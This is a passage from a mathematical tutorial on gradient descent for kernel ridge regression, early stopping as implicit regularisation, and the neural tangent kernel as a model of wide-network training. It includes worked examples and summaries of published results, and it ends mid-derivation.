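# Gradient descent on kernel ridge regression as a model of neural-network training and generalisation

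## Kernel regression, neural networks and the claim that links them

Kernel ridge regression is an old method for fitting a function to data. One formula gives the fitted function, another gives each intermediate function when gradient descent approaches it in small steps, and a third gives the approximate typical error on new data. Nobody has formulas like these for neural networks in general. But Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network trained by gradient descent behaves more and more like kernel regression with one particular kernel as its layers grow wider. This suggests that we could explain the network by explaining the regression. Whether this works depends on a chain of claims that are easy to confuse with one another.

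### Regression, networks and gradient descent

A regression task starts from n examples. Each pairs an input x_i, say the floor area and age of a house, with a number y_i, its price. The aim is a function f whose value f(x) comes close to the right price, for houses outside the list as well as those on it. The usual measure of misfit on the list is the loss

L = ½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)².

The misfit on these n examples is the training error. The test error is the average misfit on examples from the same source that were not used to choose f, and a method generalises when its test error is low. A low training error does not guarantee a low test error. For example, a function that returns the stored price for each of the n known houses and zero for every other house has no training error but a large test error.

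A neural network is a function of x with a long list of adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, which together go by the name θ. The simplest useful kind has one hidden layer:

f(x; θ) = Σ_j v_j σ(u_j · x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a hidden unit. It takes a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, adds a constant b_j, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, often σ(z) = max(0, z). The network adds up the units' outputs with weights v_j. The number of units, m, is the network's width. A deep network stacks several such layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Different settings of θ give different functions of x, and with enough units some setting will match almost any function one could draw.

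Training means looking for a good setting. Gradient descent begins at a random θ, computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and moves every parameter a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Practitioners usually estimate the slopes from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. As η shrinks towards zero, the steps approach a smooth path called gradient flow, and the theory is mostly about that path.

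When fitting a straight line, the loss is bowl-shaped and gradient descent reaches the bottom. A neural network's loss, as a function of θ, has many valleys, plateaus and saddle points. In practice, simple local methods rarely get stuck there, although Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that a classical view of optimisation would predict that they do. The functions these methods find also tend to work.

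### Kernels and kernel ridge regression

Straight-line fitting is easy because the prediction depends linearly on the parameters. A feature map keeps that advantage and still allows curves. Take inputs that are single numbers and replace each x by three features, φ(x) = (1, √2·x, x²). A weighted sum of the features, w · φ(x), is a quadratic in x but a linear function of the weights w. Now multiply the features of two inputs together and add:

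φ(x) · φ(x') = 1 + 2xx' + x²x'² = (1 + xx')².

A kernel is a function, such as k(x, x') = (1 + xx')², that measures how similar two inputs are. It equals an inner product of feature vectors but can be computed without constructing them. This holds even when there are infinitely many features, as with the popular Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/γ²), where γ sets the distance over which inputs count as similar. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, state that a function k is a kernel exactly when it is symmetric and Σ_ij c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is non-negative for every finite set of inputs and coefficients c_i. The kernel matrix K is the n-by-n table of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs.

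A kernel also defines a norm ‖f‖, which measures the size of a function f as the length of the shortest weight vector w that produces it. For a function of the form f(x) = Σ_i α_i k(x, x_i), the squared norm is αᵀKα. With the common kernels, rougher functions have larger norms.

Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that fits the data and has a small norm. It minimises

½ Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)² + ½ δ‖f‖²,

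where the ridge parameter δ sets the price of a large norm. The search runs over a space of functions that may have infinitely many dimensions, but the answer is always a weighted sum of n kernel functions, one centred on each training input, and a single linear system gives the weights:

f(x) = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y.

In this formula k(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the n training inputs, I is the identity matrix and y is the column of training labels. (Many textbooks average the squared error instead of summing it and write the penalty as λ‖f‖². Their nλ is then the same thing as δ.)

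For example, suppose y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 3 at x = 1, with the quadratic kernel above. The kernel matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, 4). Infinitely many quadratics pass through both points, including the line 3x, with squared norm 4.5, and the parabola 3x², with squared norm 9. Setting δ = 0 in the formula gives x² + 2x, whose squared norm of 3 is the smallest of any quadratic through both points. Setting δ = 1 gives (2x² + 4x + 1)/3, which lowers the squared norm to about 1.4 but misses both points, with values of 1/3 and 7/3 where the labels are 0 and 3.

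Even without a ridge, kernel regression selects the function with the smallest norm among all those that fit every label exactly, provided K is invertible.

### The puzzle

A neural network with more parameters than training examples can predict well on new inputs, although statisticians have long warned that such a model can fit anything, including the accidents of the sample, and so should predict poorly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a small version of the Inception image network, which has 1,649,402 parameters, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. (This is classification, which is closely related to regression but uses labels that stand for categories.) They trained it once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random class, using the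 same learning-rate schedule. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training set both times. On test images it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than guessing, after training on the random ones. Neither run used the standard safeguards against overfitting. Adding two of them, random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights, raised the 85.75% only to 89.05%.

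The random-label run undermines classical theory, because many of the theory's guarantees bound the gap between training and test error by some measure of what the model can fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, is the average success of the best available function at matching random labels of +1 and −1. If a network can match them all, the measure takes its maximum value and the bound guarantees nothing. Any measure that ignores the labels is the same for both runs, because they shared an architecture, a set of images and a training algorithm. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) adds that the experiment rules out the idea that the functions a network can effectively reach form a simple class, even though the same networks generalise on natural data.

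Kernel methods behave the same way. Zhang and colleagues also fitted labels exactly by solving the linear system Kα = y, with no ridge. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this gave a test error of 1.2%, and adding regularisation did not improve it. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian kernel applied to raw pixels had a test error of 46%, slightly lower than the 48% to 50% or so of their plain fully connected networks. The kernel's error fell to 17% when they first passed the images through a convolutional network with random, untrained filters, which is close to Inception's 14%. This suggests that the features a method starts from matter more than whether it is a network or a kernel machine, but the evidence is only a handful of models on one dataset.

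*To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* (Belkin, Ma and Mandal, 2018) studied the parallel more systematically. On six real datasets, kernel fits with zero or nearly zero training error came close to the lowest test error reached at any point in training, so stopping early helped little if at all. The paper also compared how long kernels took to fit random and true labels on MNIST. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖/γ), needed 7 passes through the data for random labels and 4 for true ones, while the smoother Gaussian kernel needed 873 and 20. Yet the two kernels did about equally well on test data, which counts against the idea that a method generalises because it has difficulty fitting noise.

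The small norm of the ridgeless solution also has problems as an explanation of generalisation, although it looks like a better candidate. Belkin and colleagues proved that with a Gaussian kernel and noisy labels, any function that fits the training set with some margin has a norm above A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), where n is the number of training examples, d is the number of input coordinates, and A and B are positive constants. Most of the bounds on test error then available grow with a power of the norm, so they become useless as n increases. In one synthetic experiment, corrupting 1% of the labels multiplied the norm more than tenfold, while the test error stayed at 1%, the lowest any method could achieve. Minimising the norm determines which function kernel regression picks, but any explanation of why that function predicts well has to involve how the kernel relates to the data.

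### Four claims

All this is an argument from resemblance, and two methods can share a symptom without sharing a cause. The theorem on wide networks offers something firmer, an actual equivalence in a limit. The comparison built on it contains four claims:

1. A wide network trained in small steps stays close to its linearisation. The linearisation is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its parameters, f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is the random starting point. It is linear in θ but still a curved function of x. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that below a threshold learning rate the gap between the two training paths shrinks in proportion to 1/√m or faster.
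2. Training the linearisation is gradient descent on kernel regression. The features are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each parameter. Their inner product is the network's tangent kernel, which settles into a fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, as the width grows.
3. The result is a Gaussian-process posterior mean: start from a certain bell-curve distribution over functions, condition on the data, and average what remains. For kernel ridge regression this is an exact identity, which Kanagawa and colleagues credit to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970.
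4. So the generalisation of kernel regression accounts for that of networks.

An earlier claim can hold while a later one fails. Lee and colleagues found that the linearisation tracks a wide network under other losses as well as squared error. But most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and training the linearisation with that loss is no longer least-squares regression, so claim 1 can be true where claim 2 is not. Claim 2 can be true where claim 3 is not, because a network starts from a random function and some of that randomness survives training. The formula that Jacot and colleagues derived for a fully trained wide network has two terms, the ridgeless kernel solution and a random function that vanishes at every training input. Averaging over many random starts removes the second term, which remains in any single network.

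The step to claim 4 is the largest. The first three claims are mathematical statements about very wide networks, and one could accept them and still doubt that they describe the networks people use. Lavie and colleagues write that practical networks often operate far from the kernel limit, in a feature-learning regime where internal representations adapt to the task. Claim 4 also assumes that the generalisation of kernel regression is understood, but evidence from Belkin, Ma and Mandal indicates that it was not in 2018.

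### How the comparison arose

The link between wide networks and kernels is older than the tangent kernel. In the mid-1990s Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. He did not derive the covariance of that process, which is the kernel needed to make predictions. In 1996 Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, derived it for two types of hidden unit and remarked that computing with an infinite network may be easier than with a finite one. Both were interested in Bayesian inference and did not consider gradient descent. Other researchers had extended the limit to deep networks by 2018, when Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler analysed training and found that a second, related kernel, the tangent kernel, governs it. In 2019 Lee and colleagues added the parameter-space version and experiments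 on networks of practical size. By then Lénaïc Chizat and co-workers had objected that this "lazy" kind of training, in which the parameters hardly move, might be too simple to describe realistic networks. Much of the later theory took up that objection. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes a shift in the field's attention from the lazy regime to the dynamics of feature learning.

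## Gradient descent on kernel ridge regression

The formula k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹y gives the final predictions of kernel ridge regression but doesn't describe training. Gradient descent changes a neural network's predictions step by step, and practitioners often stop it before it converges. The natural counterpart is kernel regression trained by gradient descent, which also has a formula for its predictions at every point in training.

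### The training path

Write the fitted function as f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the feature vector and w holds the weights, and leave out the penalty for now. The slope of the loss with respect to w is Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)φ(x_i), so gradient flow changes the weights at the rate

dw/dt = −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)φ(x_i).

Taking the inner product of both sides with φ(x) turns this into an equation for the function itself:

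df(x)/dt = −Σ_i k(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i).

The features now enter only through kernel values. If the prediction at x_i is too low, training raises the function at x_i and at every other input in proportion to its similarity to x_i. Jacot and colleagues call the sum on the right, divided by n, the kernel gradient. The loss depends only on the function's values at the training inputs, but the kernel extends each correction to the rest of the input space.

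Let u be the column of predictions at the n training inputs. Then

du/dt = −K(u − y).

These are n coupled equations, and the eigenvectors of K uncouple them. An eigenvector v_i is a direction that K only stretches, so Kv_i = λ_i v_i. K has n orthogonal eigenvectors because it is symmetric, and its eigenvalues λ_i are nonnegative. Along v_i, the error shrinks as exp(−λ_i t). If the flow starts from f = 0, then by time t it has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of the labels' component along v_i.

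Each eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue also defines a function, ψ_i(x) = k(x, X)v_i/λ_i, which takes the values in v_i at the training inputs and extends them to all others. This is an eigenmode. With eigenvectors of unit length, the prediction at any input is

f(x, t) = Σ_i (1 − exp(−λ_i t))(v_i · y)ψ_i(x).

The squared norm of ψ_i is 1/λ_i, so the modes that gradient descent learns last also have the largest norms. With common kernels, these are the rough modes. Gradient descent never learns a mode with eigenvalue zero. For example, if the same input appears twice with different labels, training never fits the difference between the labels.

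When the loss is a sum over examples, the speeds also depend on the amount of data, because the eigenvalues of K grow roughly in proportion to n. In *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026) likewise found, using a theory of typical training sets, that a mode's learning speed rises with both its kernel eigenvalue and the number of examples.

Adding the penalty ½δ‖f‖² adds a pull towards zero:

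du/dt = −K(u − y) − δu.

Each mode now moves at the rate λ_i + δ, and it heads for the fraction λ_i/(λ_i + δ) instead of 1. The penalty makes training converge faster, to a function that fits less. Modes with λ_i far above δ end up almost fully fitted, and modes with λ_i far below δ hardly appear. For predictions anywhere, the path is

f(x, t) = k(x, X)(K + δI)⁻¹(I − exp(−(K + δI)t))y,

where the exponential of a matrix keeps its eigenvectors and exponentiates its eigenvalues. As t grows the exponential vanishes and leaves the closed-form solution. Neural Tangents, a software library for wide networks, uses a formula of this kind to jump straight to the predictions at any training time.

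### A two-point example

Suppose there are two training inputs with labels y = (1, 0), and K has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). A test input has a kernel value of 0.8 with the first training input and 0.6 with the second.

The eigenvectors of K point along (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.5, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.5. In the first pattern both points have the same value, and in the second they have opposite values. The labels contain equal amounts of each, since (1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1). At the test input the first pattern takes the value (0.8 + 0.6)/1.5 = 0.933 and the second (0.8 − 0.6)/0.5 = 0.4. Halving these gives

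f(x, t) = 0.467(1 − exp(−1.5t)) + 0.2(1 − exp(−0.5t)).

By t = 2 the flow has fitted 95% of the shared pattern but only 63% of the contrast. It predicts 0.791 and 0.159 at the training inputs and 0.570 at the test input. If training continues, the training predictions reach 1 and 0, and the test prediction rises to 0.667.

With δ = 0.5, the modes converge to 75% and 50% instead. The test prediction is 0.430 at t = 2 and converges to 0.450, while the predictions at the training inputs converge to 0.625 and 0.125. The test prediction is close to its limit by t = 2 because δ raises the two rates from 1.5 and 0.5 to 2 and 1.

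### Why the unpenalised path ends at the smallest norm

If K is invertible, the closed-form solution at δ = 0 is the smallest-norm function that fits every label. Gradient flow started from zero converges to the same function, although its loss has no norm penalty.

The reason is where the weights can go. They start at zero, and every change to them is a weighted sum of the training features φ(x_1), …, φ(x_n), so the final w is such a sum too. Take any other weight vector w' that fits all the labels. Since w and w' give the same predictions at the training inputs, the difference w' − w is at right angles to every φ(x_i), and therefore to w. By Pythagoras,

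‖w'‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w' − w‖²,

so w' is longer. In the earlier example with quadratic features and the points (0, 0) and (1, 3), the flow ends at x² + 2x, with squared norm 3. The line 3x also fits both points, but its weights contain an extra piece of squared length 1.5 that no training step could have produced.

The argument relies on the weights starting at zero. Otherwise, the part of the starting vector orthogonal to all the training features never changes, and the flow ends at the interpolating function closest to the starting function. A ridge penalty removes this dependence over time because it shrinks that part by the factor exp(−δt). This matters for networks, which start from a random function instead of zero.

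The kernel also has to stay the same throughout training. If it changes, the differential equation for f still holds, but it no longer has a closed-form solution, and the final kernel alone does not determine the function that gradient descent reaches. *Changing the Kernel During Training Leads to Double Descent in Kernel Regression* (Allerbo, 2023) compares two ways of using a very narrow kernel, under which only nearly identical inputs count as similar. Using the narrow kernel throughout gave a function that matched the training points but dropped to zero between them. Starting gradient descent with a wide kernel and narrowing it during training gave a function that also matched the training points and predicted well between them.

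### Three procedures with one answer

People use "solving kernel ridge regression" to mean any of three procedures, which produce the same final function when K is invertible but reach it in different ways.

The closed-form solution finds the weights α on the n kernel functions by solving (K + δI)α = y, which takes on the order of n³ operations. It gives the final weights directly, so there is no sequence of intermediate weights to follow over training time.

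Descent in function space is the process derived above, and it is the same thing as descent on the feature weights w. A computer can run it even when there are infinitely many features, because w is always a sum Σ_i α_i φ(x_i), and it is enough to keep track of the n coefficients:

dα/dt = y − (K + δI)α.

Descent on the dual coefficients starts from the same α but treats these n numbers as the parameters. It writes the ridge objective in terms of them,

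½‖y − Kα‖² + ½δαᵀKα,

and follows its slope, K((K + δI)α − y). The extra factor of K changes the speeds. Modes now move at the rate λ_i(λ_i + δ), or λ_i² without a penalty. In the two-point example, the shared pattern used to move three times as fast as the contrast and now moves nine times as fast. By t = 2 this procedure has fitted 98.9% of one and 39.3% of the other, and it predicts 0.540 at the test input instead of 0.570.

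Only gradient descent in function space matches the training of a network, because the changes in a linearised network's parameters correspond to w and nothing in the network corresponds to α. An experiment that runs gradient descent on α will reach the right final function, but its learning curves and early-stopped solutions will differ from the network's.

Allerbo (2023), in *Fast Robust Kernel Regression through Sign Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, shows that a small change to the objective removes the mismatch. Measuring the misfit as (y − Kα)ᵀK⁻¹(y − Kα) and the penalty as δ‖α‖² keeps the same minimiser, but the gradient becomes (K + δI)α − y, as in function space. K⁻¹ cancels in the gradient, so there is no need to compute it.

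*Stochastic Gradient Descent for Gaussian Processes Done Right* (2023) compared the usual objective for α with one whose gradient lacks the extra factor of K on POL, a standard regression dataset. The second objective stayed stable with steps up to 500 times as large, converged faster and reached a better solution. On the same dataset, however, *Scalable Gaussian Processes* (2025) found that the usual objective reduces the error in the training predictions faster when both objectives use the same step size, small enough for both to be stable. This is consistent with the convergence rates, because squaring the eigenvalues speeds up modes with eigenvalues above 1 and slows down the rest.

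The terms "primal" and "dual" can be confusing here. Both works call the usual objective for α "primal" and the better-behaved one "dual", although α is itself commonly called the vector of dual coefficients. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) notes that the kernel and Gaussian process literatures use the two words in opposite senses. It is safer to tell the objectives apart by checking whether the gradient has an extra factor of K.

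### The limit on step size

Real gradient descent takes steps of some size η. In function space, without a penalty, each step multiplies the error in mode i by 1 − ηλ_i. After k steps the fitted fraction is 1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k, which approaches 1 − exp(−λ_i t) when η is small and t = kη. The errors shrink only if every factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

η < 2/λ_max,

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of K. With a penalty the limit is 2/(λ_max + δ), and for descent on α with the usual objective and no penalty it is 2/λ_max².

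In the example, the step-size limit is 2/1.5 = 1.33. Twenty steps of size 0.1 give a test prediction of 0.577, close to the flow's 0.570 at the same total time. Two steps of size 1 give 0.500. Each step of size 1.4 multiplies the error in the shared pattern by −1.1, so the error changes sign and grows by 10% per step, and training diverges.

The fastest mode limits the step size for all the others, so the number of steps needed to fit the slowest mode is roughly proportional to the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, or to the square of that ratio for descent on α. If the eigenvalues span a factor of ten thousand, descent on α takes hundreds of millions of steps instead of tens of thousands.

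When the learning rate is between 1/λ_max and 2/λ_max, the modes with the largest eigenvalues overshoot, so their fitted fraction is above 1 after an odd number of steps. The fitted fraction never exceeds 1 under gradient flow, and it does so under a ridge penalty only if δ is negative.

### Early stopping as an approximate ridge penalty

Training labels usually contain noise. If the noise is independent from one example to the next, it contributes equally, on average, to every eigenvector of K. When the kernel suits the task, most of the signal lies in the modes with large eigenvalues, and the modes with small eigenvalues, which the flow fits slowly, hold mainly noise. Stopping the flow before it has fitted these slow modes then removes more noise than signal. A ridge penalty has much the same effect. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least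 Squares*, trace early stopping back at least forty years in applied mathematics and thirty in neural networks.

To compare the two, set δ = 1/t. The flow then fits the fraction 1 − exp(−λ_i t) of mode i, and ridge regression fits λ_i t/(1 + λ_i t). These are 1 − 1/exp(λ_i t) and 1 − 1/(1 + λ_i t), so the ridge solution results from replacing an exponential with the first two terms of its series. They agree closely when λ_i t is small and come together again when it is very large:

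| λ_i t | Fraction fitted by flow stopped at t | Fraction fitted by ridge with δ = 1/t | Ridge parameter that would match the flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.95/t |
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.333 | 0.77/t |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.58/t |
| 2.5 | 0.918 | 0.714 | 0.22/t |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.0005/t |

The gap is largest, at about 0.204, near λ_i t = 2.5. Allerbo squares this maximum to bound the squared distance between the two sets of training predictions by 0.0415‖y‖². In the two-point example with t = 2 and δ = 0.5, the squared distance is 0.029, and the test predictions are 0.570 and 0.450.

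Changing δ narrows the gap without closing it. With δ = 0.167, ridge regression also predicts 0.570 at the test input, but at the training inputs it predicts 0.825 and 0.075 where the stopped flow has 0.791 and 0.159. The last column of the table shows why no single δ can work. Ali and colleagues proved that a stopped flow is exactly the solution of a penalised problem in which each mode has its own ridge parameter. In the present notation it is

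δ_i = λ_i/(exp(λ_i t) − 1).

For slow modes this is close to 1/t, and for fast ones it is nearly zero. In the example it is 0.079 for the shared pattern and 0.291 for the contrast. Early stopping is therefore more selective than an ordinary ridge penalty. It leaves the fast modes nearly untouched, whereas a ridge penalty strong enough to suppress the slow modes also shrinks the fast ones noticeably.

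The stopped flow also fits more of every mode than ridge regression with δ = 1/t. This helps when the labels are clean but hurts when some are badly wrong. In a test on 100 points from a sine curve with occasional extreme errors, Allerbo found that the outliers distorted early-stopped gradient descent more than ridge regression, even after tuning both by cross-validation.

### How far apart their errors can be

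Similar fitted functions need not have similar errors, so Ali and colleagues compared the errors directly. They assumed that each label is a linear function of the features plus noise with mean zero and constant variance σ², and they measured a method's risk, its expected squared error. For any set of inputs, any true function of this form and any t, the risk of gradient flow stopped at t is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with δ = 1/t. (The constant is 1.6862 before rounding. They average the loss over examples, which rescales their t and their ridge parameter by n in opposite directions and leaves the relation between them unchanged.)

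The proof takes a few lines and shows where the constant comes from. Suppose the true function has the component a in some mode, and let z = λ_i t. At the training inputs, the expected squared error in that mode is

exp(−2z)a² + (1 − exp(−z))²σ² for the stopped flow, and

a²/(1 + z)² + z²σ²/(1 + z)² for ridge regression.

In each line, the first term is the signal not yet fitted and the second is the noise fitted by mistake. The flow's first term is never larger than ridge regression's, because exp(z) ≥ 1 + z. Its second term can be larger, but by a factor of at most 1.2985² = 1.69. Ridge regression's error, however, can exceed the flow's by any factor. For example, with noiseless labels and z = 10, ridge regression leaves 9% of the mode unfitted and the flow leaves 0.005%.

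This result holds for every true function when risk means the error in the weights or in the predictions at the training inputs. For new inputs, the case that matters for generalisation, Ali and colleagues could prove it only on average over true functions whose weights have no preferred direction in feature space. They wrote that it was unclear whether it held for each function separately. Under the same averaging, the risk at the best stopping time is between 1 and 1.2147 times the risk at the best ridge parameter. The ratio cannot be lower than 1 because ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty is optimal for weights of that kind. In their simulations, the two risks were much closer than the bounds guarantee. With 500 examples and 1,000 features, the largest ratio along the path was 1.22 and the ratio at the two optima was 1.0036. When they paired solutions by the norm of the weights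 instead of by δ = 1/t, the two risks never differed by more than about half a per cent, so much of the apparent disagreement comes from the rule for matching t with δ.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) answered the open question up to a constant factor in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*. For every ridge parameter, there is a stopping time at which gradient descent's risk on new inputs is at most a constant times that of ridge regression, whatever the direction of the true weights. The constant can be larger than 1.69, and it depends on the distribution of the features and on a cap on the signal-to-noise ratio. The theorem also assumes that the features are statistically independent after rescaling. Most kernel features are not, since they are all functions of the same input, so the theorem is good evidence for kernel regression but not quite a proof.

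Wu and colleagues show that the reverse is false, since even a perfectly tuned ridge penalty can do worse than early stopping by a factor that grows as a power of n. This happens when the signal is concentrated in the fastest modes, because a penalty large enough to suppress noise in the slow modes also shrinks the signal. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall off as i^(−a), and r measures how strongly the signal favours the fast modes, early stopping achieves a squared error of order n^(−2ar/(1 + 2ar)). Ridge regression matches this rate up to r = 1 and then stops improving, which statisticians call saturation. With a = 2 and r = 3, the squared error is of order n^(−0.92) for early stopping and n^(−0.80) for ridge regression.

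*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) shows that in a high-dimensional linear model the best explicit ridge penalty can be nearly statistically efficient, while the best early stopping cannot. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, though it looks like the opposite, because they ignore constant factors and efficiency depends on them. Ridge regression does better by a modest constant factor when the signal is spread evenly over the features, and early stopping can do better by a growing margin when the signal is in the fast modes.

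These results do not automatically carry over to stochastic gradient descent. Wu and colleagues constructed problems with a very large number of tiny, equal eigenvalues. On these problems, a single pass of stochastic gradient descent has an error of order log(n)/n, while full gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2), even with the best stopping time. If the eigenvalues decay steadily, as in a power law, full gradient descent is never worse than stochastic gradient descent by more than a constant factor.

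### When to stop

Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, worked out how a good stopping time depends on the amount of data. They compare gradient descent on the n training examples with a hypothetical run on the entire population from which the examples came. Both runs start at zero. The population run has no noise to fit, so it converges to the best possible predictor. The run on the training examples stays close to it for a while and then drifts away, usually towards a function that overfits.

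After t steps of constant size on the averaged loss, the real run's error is at most the ideal run's distance from its target plus the gap between the two runs. The distance shrinks as t^(−r), where r again measures how strongly the signal is concentrated in the fast modes, and the gap grows no faster than t/√n. The distance dominates early in training and the gap dominates later. Setting the two equal gives a stopping time of n^(1/(2r + 2)) steps and an error of order n^(−r/(2r + 2)). For r = 1 and 10,000 examples, the stopping time is ten steps.

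That is very early, partly because the bound on the gap is loose. Yao and colleagues themselves describe their rates as suboptimal, and Wu and colleagues later derived faster ones. Their picture of two diverging runs has lasted, as has their observation, based on the best upper bounds then known, that early stopping avoids saturation. The rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows r for a real dataset. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, gave a stopping rule that depends on the data and needs no held-out examples. Most practitioners instead watch the error on held-out data. This takes little computation with gradient descent, since one run passes through every level of regularisation from the strongest to none, while the closed-form solution needs a new calculation for each δ.

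## The neural tangent kernel and when it stays fixed

A neural network trained by gradient flow follows the same differential equation as kernel regression, but its kernel depends on its parameters and so changes during training. The less the kernel changes, the more closely the network behaves like kernel regression.

### The tangent-kernel identity

Let f(x; θ) be any function that is differentiable in its parameters. Write ∇f(x) for the list of slopes of the output at x, one for each parameter. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the parameters move at the rate

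dθ/dt = −Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i)∇f(x_i).

As θ moves, the chain rule gives the change in the output at any input x as ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Combining the two,

df(x)/dt = −Σ_i k_t(x, x_i)(f(x_i) − y_i), where k_t(x, x') = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x').

The function k_t is the empirical neural tangent kernel (NTK) at time t, and its features are the slopes at that time. At the training inputs the equation becomes du/dt = −K_t(u − y), as stated in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019). The derivation is exact and holds for any width and architecture. For a different loss, the slope of that loss with respect to the output replaces f(x_i) − y_i.

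The identity implies that the loss falls at the rate (u − y)ᵀK_t(u − y), so if the smallest eigenvalue of K_t stays above some positive number, the training error goes to zero even if the kernel changes a lot. Predicting the network's outputs on new inputs is harder. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the kernel is a sum over every parameter, varies over training and depends on the random starting values. Prediction would require knowing k_t at every moment, which generally means training the network.

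Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show that the kernel k_t is the same for all parameter values if and only if f is linear in its parameters. Ordinary networks are not linear in this way, so their kernels can at best be nearly constant over the parameter values reached during training.

### Why width steadies the kernel

Liu and colleagues work through a small case. The input x is a single number and the network is

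f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j σ(w_j x),

where σ is smooth, each output weight v_j is fixed at +1 or −1, and training adjusts only the hidden weights w_j, which start as standard Gaussian draws. The slope with respect to w_j is v_j σ'(w_j x)x/√m, so the tangent kernel is an average over the m units:

k(x, x') = (1/m) Σ_j σ'(w_j x)σ'(w_j x')xx'.

Suppose training has to change an output by about 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the output's slope with respect to that weight, which is about 1/√m. Each move therefore changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and the m changes have the same sign, so they add up to about 1. With m = 10,000 units, each weight moves by about 0.01 and contributes about 0.0001 to the output. Each term in the kernel depends on only one of these weights, so each term changes by about 0.01, and their average can't change by much more than that.

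The average often changes by less, because whether w_j goes up or down depends on the sign of v_j, so many of the changes in the kernel cancel. In this network, what remains is of order 1/m. Lee and colleagues measured something similar in ReLU networks (σ(z) = max(0, z)) with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST digits. The kernel's relative change over 2¹⁷ steps shrank with width at a rate closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m that their theory guarantees. The random starting weights put the kernel at initialisation about 1/√m away from its infinite-width limit, so in a wide network they can affect the kernel more than training does.

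When m weights each move by 1/√m, the whole parameter vector moves a distance of √(m × 1/m) = 1, whatever the width. The common summary that the parameters hardly move, which Halverson writes as |θ(t) − θ(0)| ≪ 1, is therefore true of each parameter but not of the whole vector. Liu and colleagues point out that the distance could not be much smaller, because the output has to change by an amount of order one and its slope in any direction is also of order one.

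The curvature does shrink as the width m grows. The linearisation leaves out the second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. In this network they form a diagonal matrix with entries v_j σ''(w_j x)x²/√m, because no two hidden weights interact. The error of the linearisation is at most half the size of the largest entry times the squared distance the weights move, so for a fixed distance it is at most of order 1/√m. Liu and colleagues prove that in deep networks with a linear output layer, the norm of the second-derivative matrix also shrinks as 1/√m, up to logarithmic factors, while the slope stays of order one. This holds everywhere within a fixed distance of the starting point.

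### Computing the limiting kernel

As the width grows, averages over random units settle down to expected values, and the kernel at initialisation becomes a fixed function that one can calculate. Jacot and colleagues gave a recursion that builds it one layer at a time, along with the NNGP kernel, the covariance of the untrained network's outputs. Let C and T be the NNGP kernel and the NTK of a network up to some layer. Both start as

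C(x, x') = T(x, x') = x · x'/d + β²,

where d is the number of input coordinates and β sets the influence of the constants b_j, called biases. To add a layer, take a pair of Gaussian variables (u, v) with mean zero, variances C(x, x) and C(x', x'), and covariance C(x, x'). The kernels of the deeper network are

C_new = E[σ(u)σ(v)] + β²,

T_new = C_new + T · E[σ'(u)σ'(v)].

The variables are Gaussian by the central limit theorem, since the input to each unit is a sum of many independent random terms. In the second line, C_new is the contribution of the new layer's weights, whose gradients are the activities of the units below. The other term is the contribution of the earlier layers. Their gradients pass back through σ, which multiplies the old kernel by the average product of σ' at the two inputs.

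For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the expectations have closed forms. Take inputs of unit length, leave out the biases, and scale the network as

f(x) = √(2/m) Σ_j v_j max(0, u_j · x),

with all weights starting as standard Gaussian draws. This is the scaling that Arora and colleagues use, and it makes the NNGP kernel equal to 1 when the two inputs are the same. If φ is the angle between the inputs, then

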